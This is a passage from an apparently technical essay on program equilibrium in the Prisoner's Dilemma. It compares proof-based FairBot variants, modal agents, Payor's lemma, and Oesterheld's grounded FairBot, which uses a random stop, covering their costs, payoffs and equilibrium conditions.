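Neither version helps against an opponent that defects because its own long search fails. One such opponent searches all strings of up to m characters for a proof of a contradiction in S, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If S is consistent, this program always defects. But proving that it does essentially means proving the consistency statement Con(m), and by Friedman and Pudlák's bound, such a proof needs at least m^ε symbols for some ε > 0.

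If ε were 1/2 and m were 10¹², for example, the proof would have at least a million symbols, although m adds only 13 characters to the program. Adding a few more digits to m would put the proof beyond whatever budget FairBot has. FairBot would then exhaust both searches and defect, having done twice the work for no benefit.

A proof that a search failed can be far shorter than the search itself, because it doesn't have to list all of the about 64^m candidates. Pudlák also showed that, for systems such as PA, a number of symbols polynomial in m is enough. S can define truth for sentences of at most m symbols, prove that the axioms are true in this sense and that each rule preserves truth, and conclude that no proof of m symbols ends in a contradiction. FairBot would still have to find such a proof, and a blind search is already infeasible for a proof of even a few hundred characters.

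Some failures are harder to prove than this one. A FairBot whose budget is slightly too small for it to cooperate with its copy defects because there is no proof within that budget that the copy cooperates. The consistency of S doesn't explain why there is no such proof. If there were one, the program would find it and cooperate, so the proof would be correct and there would be no contradiction. A proof in S that the program defects has to show that a particular self-fulfilling statement has no proof of m characters, and there may be no better way than to go through all the strings.

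The remedy certainly fails against Duclaux and colleagues' program that searches for a proof that it will itself defect. A FairBot with two searches and roughly the same budget finds neither a proof that this program cooperates nor a proof that it defects.

### Opponents with no short proof

Some programs cooperate but have no short proof that they do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is always the same. So no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever return C.

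The same limit applies to the programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), although they don't search for proofs. These programs would have to determine whether a simulated opponent's move depends on its private random numbers, which is undecidable. They instead check whether the opponent reads the numbers at all, which is easier, but they then treat an opponent that reads the numbers and ignores them as if it had used them.

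With a limit on proof length, FairBot can decide whether a proof of cooperation exists within the limit by trying every string up to that length. But no limit computable from the opponent's code is high enough for every opponent that cooperates. If one were, searching up to it would decide whether any given program returns C, which Rice's theorem rules out. So whatever allowance G a player chooses, FairBot will defect against some programs that cooperate with it.

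If the opponent halts, a record of its run is a proof of what it does. Each line of the record gives the machine's state after one more step and follows from the previous line by the rules of the programming language. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behavior. This proof is about as long as the run, or longer if every line has to describe the whole memory.

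A record of the opponent's run is also the one kind of proof that needs no search. FairBot could get a 200-step record by running the opponent for 200 steps, whereas finding the same text by trying strings would take more than 10³⁶¹ attempts. A FairBot that ran its opponent first would handle any opponent that decides quickly and by itself.

A step-by-step record of another FairBot's search can't be the shortest proof that it cooperates, because the record has to include the proof at which the search stops and is therefore always longer than that proof. Two FairBots cooperate because of a proof that shows what a search will do without going through its steps. Such proofs are the reason for using proofs at all, and FairBot can't get them by running anything.

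Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because nobody can interpret some opponents. They write that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network. A network's code is mostly a list of numerical weights, and nobody wrote them to follow a plan that a short proof could describe.

Researchers have built tools that prove facts about neural networks, but the proofs take a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking whether a network of ReLU units always satisfies a given condition is NP-complete. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into 0 (off). Each unit that could be on or off over the range of inputs being checked doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although the tools can usually rule out large groups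 of them at once.

The 2025 benchmarks for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools had to show that limited changes to the pixels of a particular image couldn't change its label. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters, and "this network cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with it" is a far more complicated condition than a fixed label for one image.

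FairBot's problem is narrower than those in the competition because it involves only one input, FairBot's source code. If the network is deterministic and chooses its move in one pass, a record of that pass proves what the move is. A pass through VGG16 takes about 15 billion multiplications, so the record would have at least 15 billion steps, but an ordinary computer can produce it in well under a minute. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for this case, and the proof doesn't require understanding the weights.

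The record is much less useful when the network's choice depends on further computation, such as running FairBot or searching for proofs itself, because the record then has to include all of that computation. The alternative is a general argument that the network would cooperate if it had a proof of FairBot's cooperation. The argument for two FairBots relies on a statement of this kind, which S derives directly from a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to derive one from billions of weights.

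Random choices make the proof even harder to find. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For a large enough budget and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.95, these lower bounds are 90% and 90.25%. If the opponent is a language model that writes a page of randomly sampled reasoning before it chooses, its probability of cooperating is a sum over every page it might write. A record of one run therefore no longer proves that this probability is at least q.

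### Proofs as a model of belief

The objections so far assume that somebody wants to run FairBot. In the interview with Filan, published in February 2026, Oesterheld said he liked the proof-based work but wondered which programs anyone could prove things about in practice. Filan said he understood the work as modeling players who have good beliefs about each other, which may or may not be exactly proofs. Oesterheld agreed and called this reading more metaphorical, with some distance between the mathematics and how things would actually work.

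Critch and colleagues apply the theory to institutions in a similar way. They imagine two organisations that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff, and that both have a policy of cooperating once they conclude that the other will. The two sign a document stating that both are going to cooperate. Members of each organisation can read the document and the inspection records, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and cooperate themselves, which makes the document true. The organisations need to carry out the inspections and have suitable policies, and then somebody has to write a page of argument, but nobody has to go through 10³⁶¹ strings.

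On this reading, the amount of computation that exhaustive search requires has little bearing on whether the theory is right. Economists simplify in a similar way when they model a shopper as solving an optimisation problem that no shopper could solve on paper. FairBot would then be a simplified description of players who understand each other well. Its main lesson would be that players can end up cooperating even when both follow the policy "I cooperate once I'm confident that you will" and neither moves first.

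Reading the proof search as a metaphor doesn't make FairBot any more usable as a program, because players in a program game have to submit code that returns a move. A player who wants to use the idea has to replace the proof search with some practical way of forming beliefs, and the theorems don't automatically apply to the replacement. Filan said he hoped that something like Löb's theorem would hold in this more relaxed setting but didn't know whether it does. The probabilistic FairBot doesn't settle the matter, because it still needs a strict proof of a statement about probabilities.

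Beliefs can also be wrong, unlike proofs in S, but with the standard payoffs they don't have to be nearly as reliable as proofs to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a belief-based program mistakes a cooperator for a defector with probability d, and a defector for a cooperator with probability e. Its opponent gets 2(1 − d) on average by cooperating and 1 + 2e by defecting, so cooperating does at least as well if d + e is no more than 1/2.

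Guessing by coin toss would only just miss that standard, with d + e = 1, but meeting it can still be hard because the players write their programs knowing how the others will judge them. The relevant value of e is therefore the error rate against the most convincing defector that anyone can write, and it could be close to 1 even if the program judges ordinary opponents almost perfectly.

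## Can programs keep proofs and avoid the long search?

Nearly all of FairBot's computation goes into looking for a proof, since checking one is quick. A player who wants to keep FairBot's guarantees can try to get the proof with less computation by choosing a statement that is easier to prove, getting the proof from somebody else, or searching more intelligently. Players can also agree to submit programs so simple in form that nobody has to search for a proof.

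### Programs written as provability formulas

A modal agent is a program whose decision rule is a formula of provability logic. If A means "the program cooperates" and B means "its opponent cooperates", FairBot's rule is A ↔ □B. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects, so its rule is A ↔ ¬□¬B. In Barasz and colleagues' definition, the opponent's move may appear only inside a □, so the program can react only to what is provable about the opponent.

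The formula may also mention what the opponent does against simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. Without this information, a modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because FairBot's cooperation is then just as provable as CooperateBot's. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when they behave identically against everyone.

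Barasz and colleagues proved that the moves two modal agents make against each other depend only on their formulas, so anyone who has the formulas can calculate the outcome, using a method called Kripke semantics. The calculation uses a row of "worlds", numbered from 0, and each sentence is true or false at each world. □P is true at a world if P is true at every lower-numbered world.

No world lies below world 0, so every sentence of the form □P is true there, even if P is a contradiction. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA can't rule out.

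When two FairBots meet, the rules are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Both boxes are true at world 0, so both programs cooperate there. At world 1, each box is true because the other program cooperates at world 0, so both cooperate again, and the same happens at every later world. Against DefectBot, B is false everywhere. FairBot cooperates at world 0, where everything counts as provable, but at world 1 □B is false and FairBot defects. The table gives FairBot's move first:

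| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 3 and above | C, C | D, D | D, C |

The value each column settles on is the actual outcome. PA proves a sentence if it is true at every world, so PA proves that two FairBots cooperate. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that is false at world 0. PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent can prove it, since the axiom excludes world 0. The last column agrees with the result Duclaux and colleagues proved for bounded programs, and the derivation here takes only a few lines.

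The calculation is short because each box can change its value only once. If □P is false at some world, it stays false at every later world, because later worlds have all the same worlds below them, plus others. If no box changes from one world to the next, none will change again, because the values at each world determine the values at the next. A match whose formulas contain 20 boxes therefore settles by world 20, and each world requires only one pass through the formulas.

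In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) report that their Haskell program calculates these outcomes efficiently, although they call the agents themselves computationally intractable. Critch and colleagues say the program is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

Calculating the outcome of a match between two known modal agents takes polynomial time only because the formulas contain no variables. To check whether something holds against every possible opponent, a designer needs a formula with a variable for the opponent's unknown move. A single row of worlds is then not enough, because the worlds can branch and the variable can be true at any combination of them. Deciding whether such a formula is a theorem of provability logic is PSPACE-complete, and Vítězslav Švejdar proved in 2003 that this is true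 even with one variable. PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That includes every problem in NP, and most complexity theorists expect the hardest to take exponential time.

### What the formulas require of the players

The worlds give the outcome when both programs have unlimited searches, which can differ from the outcome with budgets. PrudentBot and FairBot, for example, cooperate with unlimited searches but may defect when they share a proof budget. So a player can't use the method to predict a bounded FairBot. They have to submit a program that does the calculation in place of the search.

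Such a program needs its opponent's formula. Suppose the players agree on a standard evaluator, and each submits a copy of it followed by their own formula. The evaluator checks whether the opponent's code has the same form. If it does, the evaluator works out the match and plays the resulting move; otherwise, it defects.

Two of these programs with FairBot's formula form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to some other kind of code faces defection and earns at most 1, and one who switches to another formula can't exploit FairBot's. The design resembles Howard's idea of comparing only one subroutine and letting the rest of the code differ. It is more flexible than CliqueBot because players can choose different formulas, but they still have to agree on the evaluator's exact text. Without that agreement, the program would again need a proof search to show that the opponent's code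 follows some formula.

Some pairs of modal agents never reach mutual cooperation, even though both agents are willing to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues define a family called WaitFairBot, numbered by K, whose members defect at worlds 0 to K and then behave like FairBot. FairBot needs its opponent to cooperate at every lower world, so it defects against WaitFairBot from world 1 onward. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. The evaluator computes these outcomes quickly but can't prevent them.

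### Proving a conditional instead

Another approach is to keep the search but try to prove a weaker statement than "the opponent cooperates". CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, so does my opponent", which is never much harder to prove and might be easier.

CIMCIC is as safe as FairBot because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its cooperation implies the opponent's. Critch and colleagues proved that two CIMCICs cooperate when the budget is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, and that CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot.

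Their proof relies on the bounded Löb theorem, as FairBot's does, and doesn't use the conditional to find a shortcut, so the threshold remains unknown. CIMCIC still has to finish its search before it can defect against DefectBot.

With unlimited searches, CIMCIC makes the same decisions as FairBot. CIMCIC's rule is A ↔ □(A → B). Suppose □(A → B) is true at some world. It is then true at every lower world, because those have fewer worlds below them. So CIMCIC cooperates at every lower world, and since A → B is true there, its opponent does too, which makes □B true at the original world. Conversely, □B implies □(A → B), so the two conditions are true at the same worlds. Barasz and colleagues have a more general theorem that a program whose formula mentions its own move is still a modal agent and has an equivalent formula that doesn't mention it.

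### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a different way to prove cooperation, which doesn't need the self-referential sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. His lemma is:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof has five steps besides the assumption, which is line 3:

```
(1)  x → (□x → x)          true whatever x is
(2)  □x → □(□x → x)        from (1): a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x
(3)  □(□x → x) → x         the assumption
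(4)  □x → x                from (2) and (3)
(5)  □(□x → x)             from (4), which now has a proof
(6)  x                     from (5) and (3)
```

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applied Payor's Lemma to groups of programs. Let E be "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if E is provable, then E is true. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) phrases this condition as "the group is trustworthy". Since every program follows this rule, everyone cooperates if they can all prove that the group is trustworthy. This is line 3 with E in place of x, so the lemma gives E. Critch's example has three programs, which can use different proof systems as long as each one extends PA.

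Critch estimated that this takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. Cutting a proof to a third of its length would greatly shorten a blind search. Going from 600 characters to 200, for example, would reduce the number of candidate strings from about 10¹⁰⁸⁴ to 10³⁶¹, though that is still far too many to try. But a proof system with Löb's theorem as a built-in rule could skip the part of the 18 lines that proves it. Both counts also leave out the facts about the programs' code, which may take up most of a fully written proof.

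*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures the difficulty by how many worlds deep one has to look before the assumption of defection leads to a contradiction. Cooperation takes two worlds through Payor's lemma and four through Löb's theorem. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* gives a short proof of this kind for a sentence x equivalent to □(□x → x). If x were false at some world, then □x would be true and x false at some lower world. But for x to be false there, it must also be false at a still lower world, which contradicts □x.

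However, the new programs make the same decisions as FairBot. Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so a proof that the group is trustworthy exists exactly when a proof that everyone cooperates exists. Payor added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) that his constructions might be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than he had thought. The July follow-up to the March 2026 post on Kripke frames is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

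Payor also warned that □ in these arguments covers proofs of any length. Limiting proof length creates a serious problem, but it also has an advantage. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most b characters of the statement "if E has a proof of at most a characters, then E is true". The six-line argument still works if b is somewhat larger than a and large enough for the proof of line 4. It doesn't use the general rule about how long S takes to verify its own proofs, which required most of the effort in Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation. The threshold might therefore be lower and easier to calculate than FairBot's.

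The problem arises against DefectBot, where E is false and S can easily prove that it is false. The statement the program tries to prove then amounts to "E has no proof of at most a characters", which follows from the consistency statement Con(n) for an n slightly larger than a. By Pudlák's result, S can prove Con(n) in a number of symbols polynomial in n. If b is larger than that polynomial, the program finds the proof and cooperates with DefectBot. If b is only slightly larger than a, the program's safety depends on whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. This is the same open question that leaves the outcome of FairBot against CupodTrollBot undecided. FairBot and CIMCIC don't have this weakness at any budget.

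Payor's lemma may be more useful for players who rely on probable beliefs, because Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. Demski notes that you can be confident your belief about something is accurate without thinking the thing itself is likely. For instance, you can trust a weather forecaster without expecting rain.

As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) explains, Payor's proof uses only two rules about □. The first is that whatever the system proves is provable. The second is that if P and "if P, then Q" are both provable, so is Q. The second rule can fail when □ means "has a probability of at least 90%", because P and "if P, then Q" can each have a probability of 90% while Q has only 80%. But line 2 needs the rule only when "if P, then Q" is certain, and Q is then at least as likely as P.

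*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) conjectures that some version of the lemma holds for many theories of probability in which beliefs can refer to themselves. It also presents a theorem that its author considered very limited evidence for the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, it would partly answer Filan's question of whether something like Löb's theorem holds for players with good beliefs instead of proofs.

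### Proofs that somebody else supplies

FairBot doesn't have to search for a proof it already has. In the simplest example, from Critch and colleagues, the first string that both programs try happens to be the proof that they cooperate, so both searches end in "a tiny fraction of a second". The theorem still applies, because the bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs go through the strings.

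In that example the proof is part of the program. With a small change, the opponent or a third party could supply it instead. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, works in a similar way. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys certain safety rules, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

In a program game, each player could submit a file of suggested proofs along with the program:

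```
HintedFairBot_k(opponent's code, suggested proof):
    if the suggestion has at most k characters and
        proves that the opponent cooperates: return C
    otherwise: do what FairBot_k does
```

A suggestion can change how long this program takes but not which move it makes, so anything true of FairBot's decisions is also true of this program's. Players also no longer have to worry much about the unknown threshold k̂. They can set k to 10¹⁰⁰, since a program with a good suggestion doesn't have to search through all those strings. This adds about a hundred digits to the code, and the length of the proof grows only with lg k.

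Somebody still has to write the proof out, since none of the papers on bounded FairBots contains it in full. If it had a billion characters, a laptop would need about 17 minutes to check it. The suggested proof also has to fit the two programs' code. Critch and colleagues mention a trade-off between fast checking and the freedom to write the programs differently.

Defecting is as slow as before, because without a valid suggestion the program still runs the full search. Deleting that search, on the assumption that an opponent who wanted to cooperate would have supplied a proof, would undermine the argument for cooperation, which relies on FairBot cooperating whenever a short enough proof exists. A program that only checks suggestions defects if it isn't given a valid proof, even when one exists.

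Two such checkers run into the regress again. The first needs a proof that the second will accept its own suggestion, and the second needs the same kind of proof about the first. The obvious proof is a record of the check, which is longer than the suggestion being checked. Each suggestion would therefore have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

A proof that established its own validity would end the regress. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has such a proof, but they leave the question open. The proof would begin with the line "This proof is a proof of C." It would follow that C is provable and therefore, by the theorem's assumption, true.

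The rules of the game could instead cut off the long search by treating any program still running after an hour as a defector. Two hinted FairBots with a good proof would cooperate well within the hour. Against DefectBot, either one would still be searching when the hour ended, so it would count as defecting.

However, a player could then submit a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and cooperates afterward. A short proof shows that this program eventually cooperates, so FairBot returns C. The opponent runs out of time, counts as a defector and earns 3. FairBot could require a proof that the opponent cooperates within an hour, but then the argument that two FairBots cooperate would fail, because a program searching every string might not find a proof within an hour even if one exists.

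### Learned theorem provers

Working theorem provers use heuristics to search for promising steps instead of trying strings in alphabetical order. HOL and Coq, two systems for writing and checking formal proofs, come with such heuristics. In a learned prover, a neural network trained partly on existing proofs suggests steps, and a conventional checker rejects the invalid ones. Critch and colleagues expect heuristic search to be crucial for real proof-based programs. They conjectured in 2022 that two FairBots using it in HOL or Coq could finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

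Learned provers have become much more capable since then. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had proved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean, taking up to three days on some of them. Language models also wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation, so they can produce long formal proofs about FairBot. Neither result measures how often a prover can find the right proof about an unfamiliar opponent within a fixed time, which a program game would require.

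A learned prover is safest to use before the game. The player runs it until it finds a proof and submits that proof as a suggestion. It doesn't matter how unreliable the prover is, because the checker tests whether the proof is valid, and the submitted program still contains the full search.

Suppose instead that a FairBot relies on the prover alone, cooperating if the prover finds a proof that the opponent cooperates and defecting otherwise. It is still unexploitable, because exploiting it would require the checker to accept a proof of a false statement. But the argument that it cooperates with its copy no longer works, because the prover can miss a proof that fits within the budget.

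The two copies might still cooperate for some other reason, but each would need a short proof that the other's neural network will find a proof. Nobody knows how to derive that short proof from the network's weights.

One fix is to run the learned prover first and, if that fails, the exhaustive search. The program then finds every proof within its budget, so the theorem applies again. Cooperation is fast if the prover is good, but defection still takes the full search, as it does with a supplied proof.

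Payor's lemma suggests a way to keep proofs without an exhaustive search. Two programs share a prover, and each cooperates if the prover finds a proof of T, the statement "if the prover finds a proof that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate". The programmer adds one rule for proving T. The prover first tries to prove that both programs cooperate and, if it succeeds, adds the line that turns this into a proof of T.

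T now has a short proof. If the prover finds a proof that both programs cooperate, then by the added rule it also finds a proof of T, and by the programs' code both then cooperate. This argument uses the added rule and a few lines of code but nothing about the network's weights. If the prover finds this proof of T, both programs cooperate, no matter how many other proofs it misses. The players can run the prover before the game to check that it finds this proof.

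This design has the same weakness against DefectBot as the bounded version of Payor's lemma. In that match, T is true because the prover never finds a proof that both programs cooperate. If the prover can show that its own attempt fails, it has proved T, and the program cooperates with a defector. A time limit too short for the prover to reproduce its whole failed attempt rules out the most obvious proof of this kind, but a shorter one might still exist. The player would have to show that the prover can't find it, which again means proving something about what a neural network will do.

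## How does simulation with a random stop replace proof?

FairBot searches for proofs because the more obvious plan, running the opponent and copying its move, never finishes against a copy of the same program. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a biased coin toss. His program, grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and copies its opponent the rest of the time:

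```
GroundedFairBot(opponent's code):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run the opponent on GroundedFairBot's code
        and return the move it returns
```

This program needs no proof system or proof budget. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the whole rule in three lines of Python. Since the program only has to run its opponent, it can also play against a neural network that nobody knows how to prove anything about.

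### A run against a copy

To toss its coin, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below ε. Suppose that A and B are both grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05. A's run might go like this, with each simulation indented under the program that started it:

```
A draws 0.62 and runs B
    B draws 0.31 and runs A
        A draws 0.88 and runs B
            B draws 0.03 and returns C
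        A returns C
    B returns C
A returns C
```

B's own move comes from a separate run with different random numbers. That run might contain 40 simulations or none, but it also ends in C, because the innermost program always returns C and the others copy it. When two copies play each other, chance therefore affects only how long they take to run.

Each simulated program has to draw a new random number. If they all reused the first one, they would all make the same choice, and with ε = 0.05 the run would go on forever 95% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) represents the random draw as a string of random bits. The program cooperates immediately if the first n bits are all 0, which happens with probability ε = 2⁻ⁿ.

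### Why the stop has to be random

A countdown would also end the regress. The program could start a counter at 20, lower it by one for each nested simulation, and cooperate when the counter reached 0. But an opponent that can read the counter could defect at 20, which occurs only in the real match, and cooperate at every lower number. The countdown program would simulate this opponent at 19, where it cooperates, and would therefore cooperate in the real match while the opponent defected.

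Under a random stop, the opponent gets the same input in a simulation as in the real match, so it can't behave well only when simulated. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that might end after any round, so the players never know whether a round is the last.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes two other attempts to avoid long chains of simulations. The first program simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This is quick, but the opponent can detect CooperateBot, cooperate in the simulation, and then defect in the real match.

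The second program copies the opponent's code, replaces each simulation of itself with the answer C, and checks whether the edited code could still return D. Grounded FairBot passes because its edited code returns C whichever way its coin falls. However, two copies of the second program defect against each other. Neither simulates the other, so there is nothing to replace, and the check can't reach a conclusion.

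### How long a run takes

A run between two copies contains at least n simulations only if the first n coin tosses all fail to stop it. This has probability (1−ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward 0 as n grows. An endless run is therefore possible but has probability 0, so the program halts with probability 1.

Adding these probabilities for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of simulations:

(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + … = (1−ε)/ε

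The average run contains 19 simulations for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01, but runs vary a lot. With ε = 0.01, about 37% contain at least 100 simulations, and about one in 23,000 contains at least 1,000.

The variation matters when the game has a time limit. Suppose the rules stop any program that needs more than 100 simulations and count it as a defector. A grounded FairBot facing a copy then fails to cooperate with probability (1−ε)¹⁰¹, which is about 0.6% for ε = 0.05 and 36% for ε = 0.01.

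The opponent may have a time limit of its own. The forum post gives the example of BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second, copies the move, and defects if the second runs out. When BudgetBot meets grounded FairBot, each simulates the other, but only grounded FairBot can stop the chain. If each simulation takes a hundredth of a second to start, the chain can pass through 50 grounded FairBots before BudgetBot's second runs out. BudgetBot times out and defects in about 8% of matches with ε = 0.05, but in about 61% with ε = 0.01. A player who expects opponents with short time limits therefore has a reason to choose a larger ε.

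When programs have a time limit, one can exploit FairBot by counting to 10¹⁰⁰ before it cooperates. This doesn't work against grounded FairBot, which would have to run the count itself and so would also time out, except with probability ε, when it cooperates outright.

### Why nobody gains by switching

Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates against grounded FairBot. The opponent can choose its move by any method, including simulation or proof, as long as it halts. Since it gets the same input each time, p is the same in the simulation as in the real match. Grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability

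q = ε + (1−ε)p.

With the standard payoffs, a player starts from the 1 point for mutual defection, gains 2 if the other player cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. The opponent's average payoff is therefore 1 + 2q − p. Substituting for q gives

1 + 2ε + p(1−2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, every p earns 2. If ε is above 1/2, grounded FairBot cooperates so often regardless of its opponent that defecting earns the opponent more. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2.

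The limit on ε depends on how valuable cooperation is. Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates still gives up 1 point but gives the other player 3 instead of 2. An opponent that cooperates with grounded FairBot gives up 1 point and raises its expected gain from FairBot's cooperation by 3(1−ε), so cooperation is a best reply as long as ε is at most 2/3, the condition Oesterheld states.

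The two players can choose different values of ε, and only one value needs to be positive. A program with ε = 0 is the plain copying program, which never halts against itself but halts and cooperates against a grounded FairBot. The chain then has half as many chances to stop, so a run of the grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 contains 38 simulations on average instead of 19. Setting ε = 0 is risky, though, because neither program halts if both players do it.

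### What defectors cost

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, but grounded FairBot does so with probability ε. Against DefectBot, grounded FairBot gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it earns 1−ε on average, compared with 1 for FairBot. DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε on average against grounded FairBot.

Reducing ε reduces this loss but makes runs against copies longer:

| ε | Average payoff against DefectBot | Average simulations against a copy | Probability of at least 100 simulations |
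|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 999 | 90% |

With a limit of 100 simulations, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 0.04 to a player's payoff against DefectBot. But if both players lower it, timeouts reduce their payoffs against each other from about 1.99 to 1.64. The smaller ε is therefore worth choosing only if a player expects to meet at least about nine defectors for every copy of itself. Without a time limit, how small ε can be depends only on how long the player is willing to wait.

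Grounded FairBot also avoids FairBot's long search before defecting. DefectBot doesn't simulate anyone, so Grounded FairBot needs at most one simulation to find out that DefectBot defects.

### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grounded FairBot does the same thing within a single match. Its outright cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's first round, and when it runs its opponent, it copies the simulated move instead of a previous one.

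Oesterheld generalised this to other strategies and other two-player games. Let π be a strategy that consists of an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. Either part can be random. The resulting program is called εGroundedπBot:

```
GroundedπBot(opponent's code):
    with probability ε: return π's opening move
    otherwise: run the opponent on GroundedπBot's code
        and return π's reply to the move it returns
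```

Each level of simulation starts another with probability 1−ε, so the chain corresponds to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. The innermost simulation plays the first round, the one that started it plays the second, and so on up to the real match. The program's payoff corresponds to the strategy's average payoff per round.

For example, when DefectBot plays tit for tat, DefectBot gets 3 in the first round and tit for tat gets 0, then both get 1 in every later round. DefectBot finishes 3 points ahead, however long the game lasts. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the lead is 3ε per round. In the program game, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε and grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε, which is also a difference of 3ε.

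Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties like this one from their strategies, so a player can apply known results about repeated games. In the interview with Filan, he gave the example of exploitability, which is how much more the opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. The equilibrium condition also carries over. With the standard payoffs, tit for tat supports cooperation in the repeated game if the probability of another round is at least 1/2, or equivalently, if ε is at most 1/2.

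Programs also inherit weaknesses. If tit for tat meets a version of itself that opens with D, the two copy each other's last move, and each alternates between C and D. The corresponding programs have a similar problem. Let x be the probability that grounded FairBot cooperates and y the probability that the version opening with D does. Then

x = ε + (1−ε)y and y = (1−ε)x,

which gives x = 1/(2−ε). With ε = 0.01, both programs cooperate only about half the time.

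A more forgiving strategy does better. Oesterheld suggested replying slightly more cooperatively than the opponent has played, hoping to lead both players to a better outcome. Suppose the first program replies to a defection by cooperating 10% of the time. With ε = 0.01, both programs then cooperate in about 92% of matches, because a long chain gives the forgiving program many chances to turn a D back into a C. However, it also cooperates with DefectBot about 11% of the time. Two copies of the forgiving program are still an equilibrium. An opponent that switches from D to C raises the program's probability of cooperating by 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 percentage points. It needs an increase of only 50 percentage points to make up for the one point of payoff it gives up by cooperating.

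The construction works only for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. Filan pointed out that it excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, because the program would also need to know its own last move. A strategy that defects forever after a single defection doesn't fit either, because it has to remember the whole history. A program that sees only one move also can't tell whether its opponent is randomising in some agreed proportion. With three or more players, a program that simulated all the others would start several simulations at every level, and their number could grow faster than the random stops ended them.

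### Is the simulation wasteful?

In the interview, Filan objected that grounded FairBot does a lot of repetitive work. The proof that lets two FairBots cooperate takes a fixed amount of time, while the number of simulations grows roughly as 1/ε, so halving the loss against DefectBot about doubles the running time. Two copies of grounded FairBot simulate each other repeatedly to reach C, which anyone could have predicted from the code.

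Oesterheld largely agreed, but replied that the programs don't have to carry out the simulations one by one. Compilers often replace a slow calculation with a faster one that gives the same result. A compiler that recognised two grounded FairBots could draw the length of the chain of calls directly from the right probability distribution, start with the opening move of whichever program comes last, and apply the replies in order. For grounded FairBot, the opening move is always C and every reply copies it, so the compiler could just return C.

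Other reply rules also allow a shortcut. The two equations for x and y give the exact probability that each program cooperates, so a compiler could solve them and toss a single biased coin. The time this takes doesn't depend on ε.

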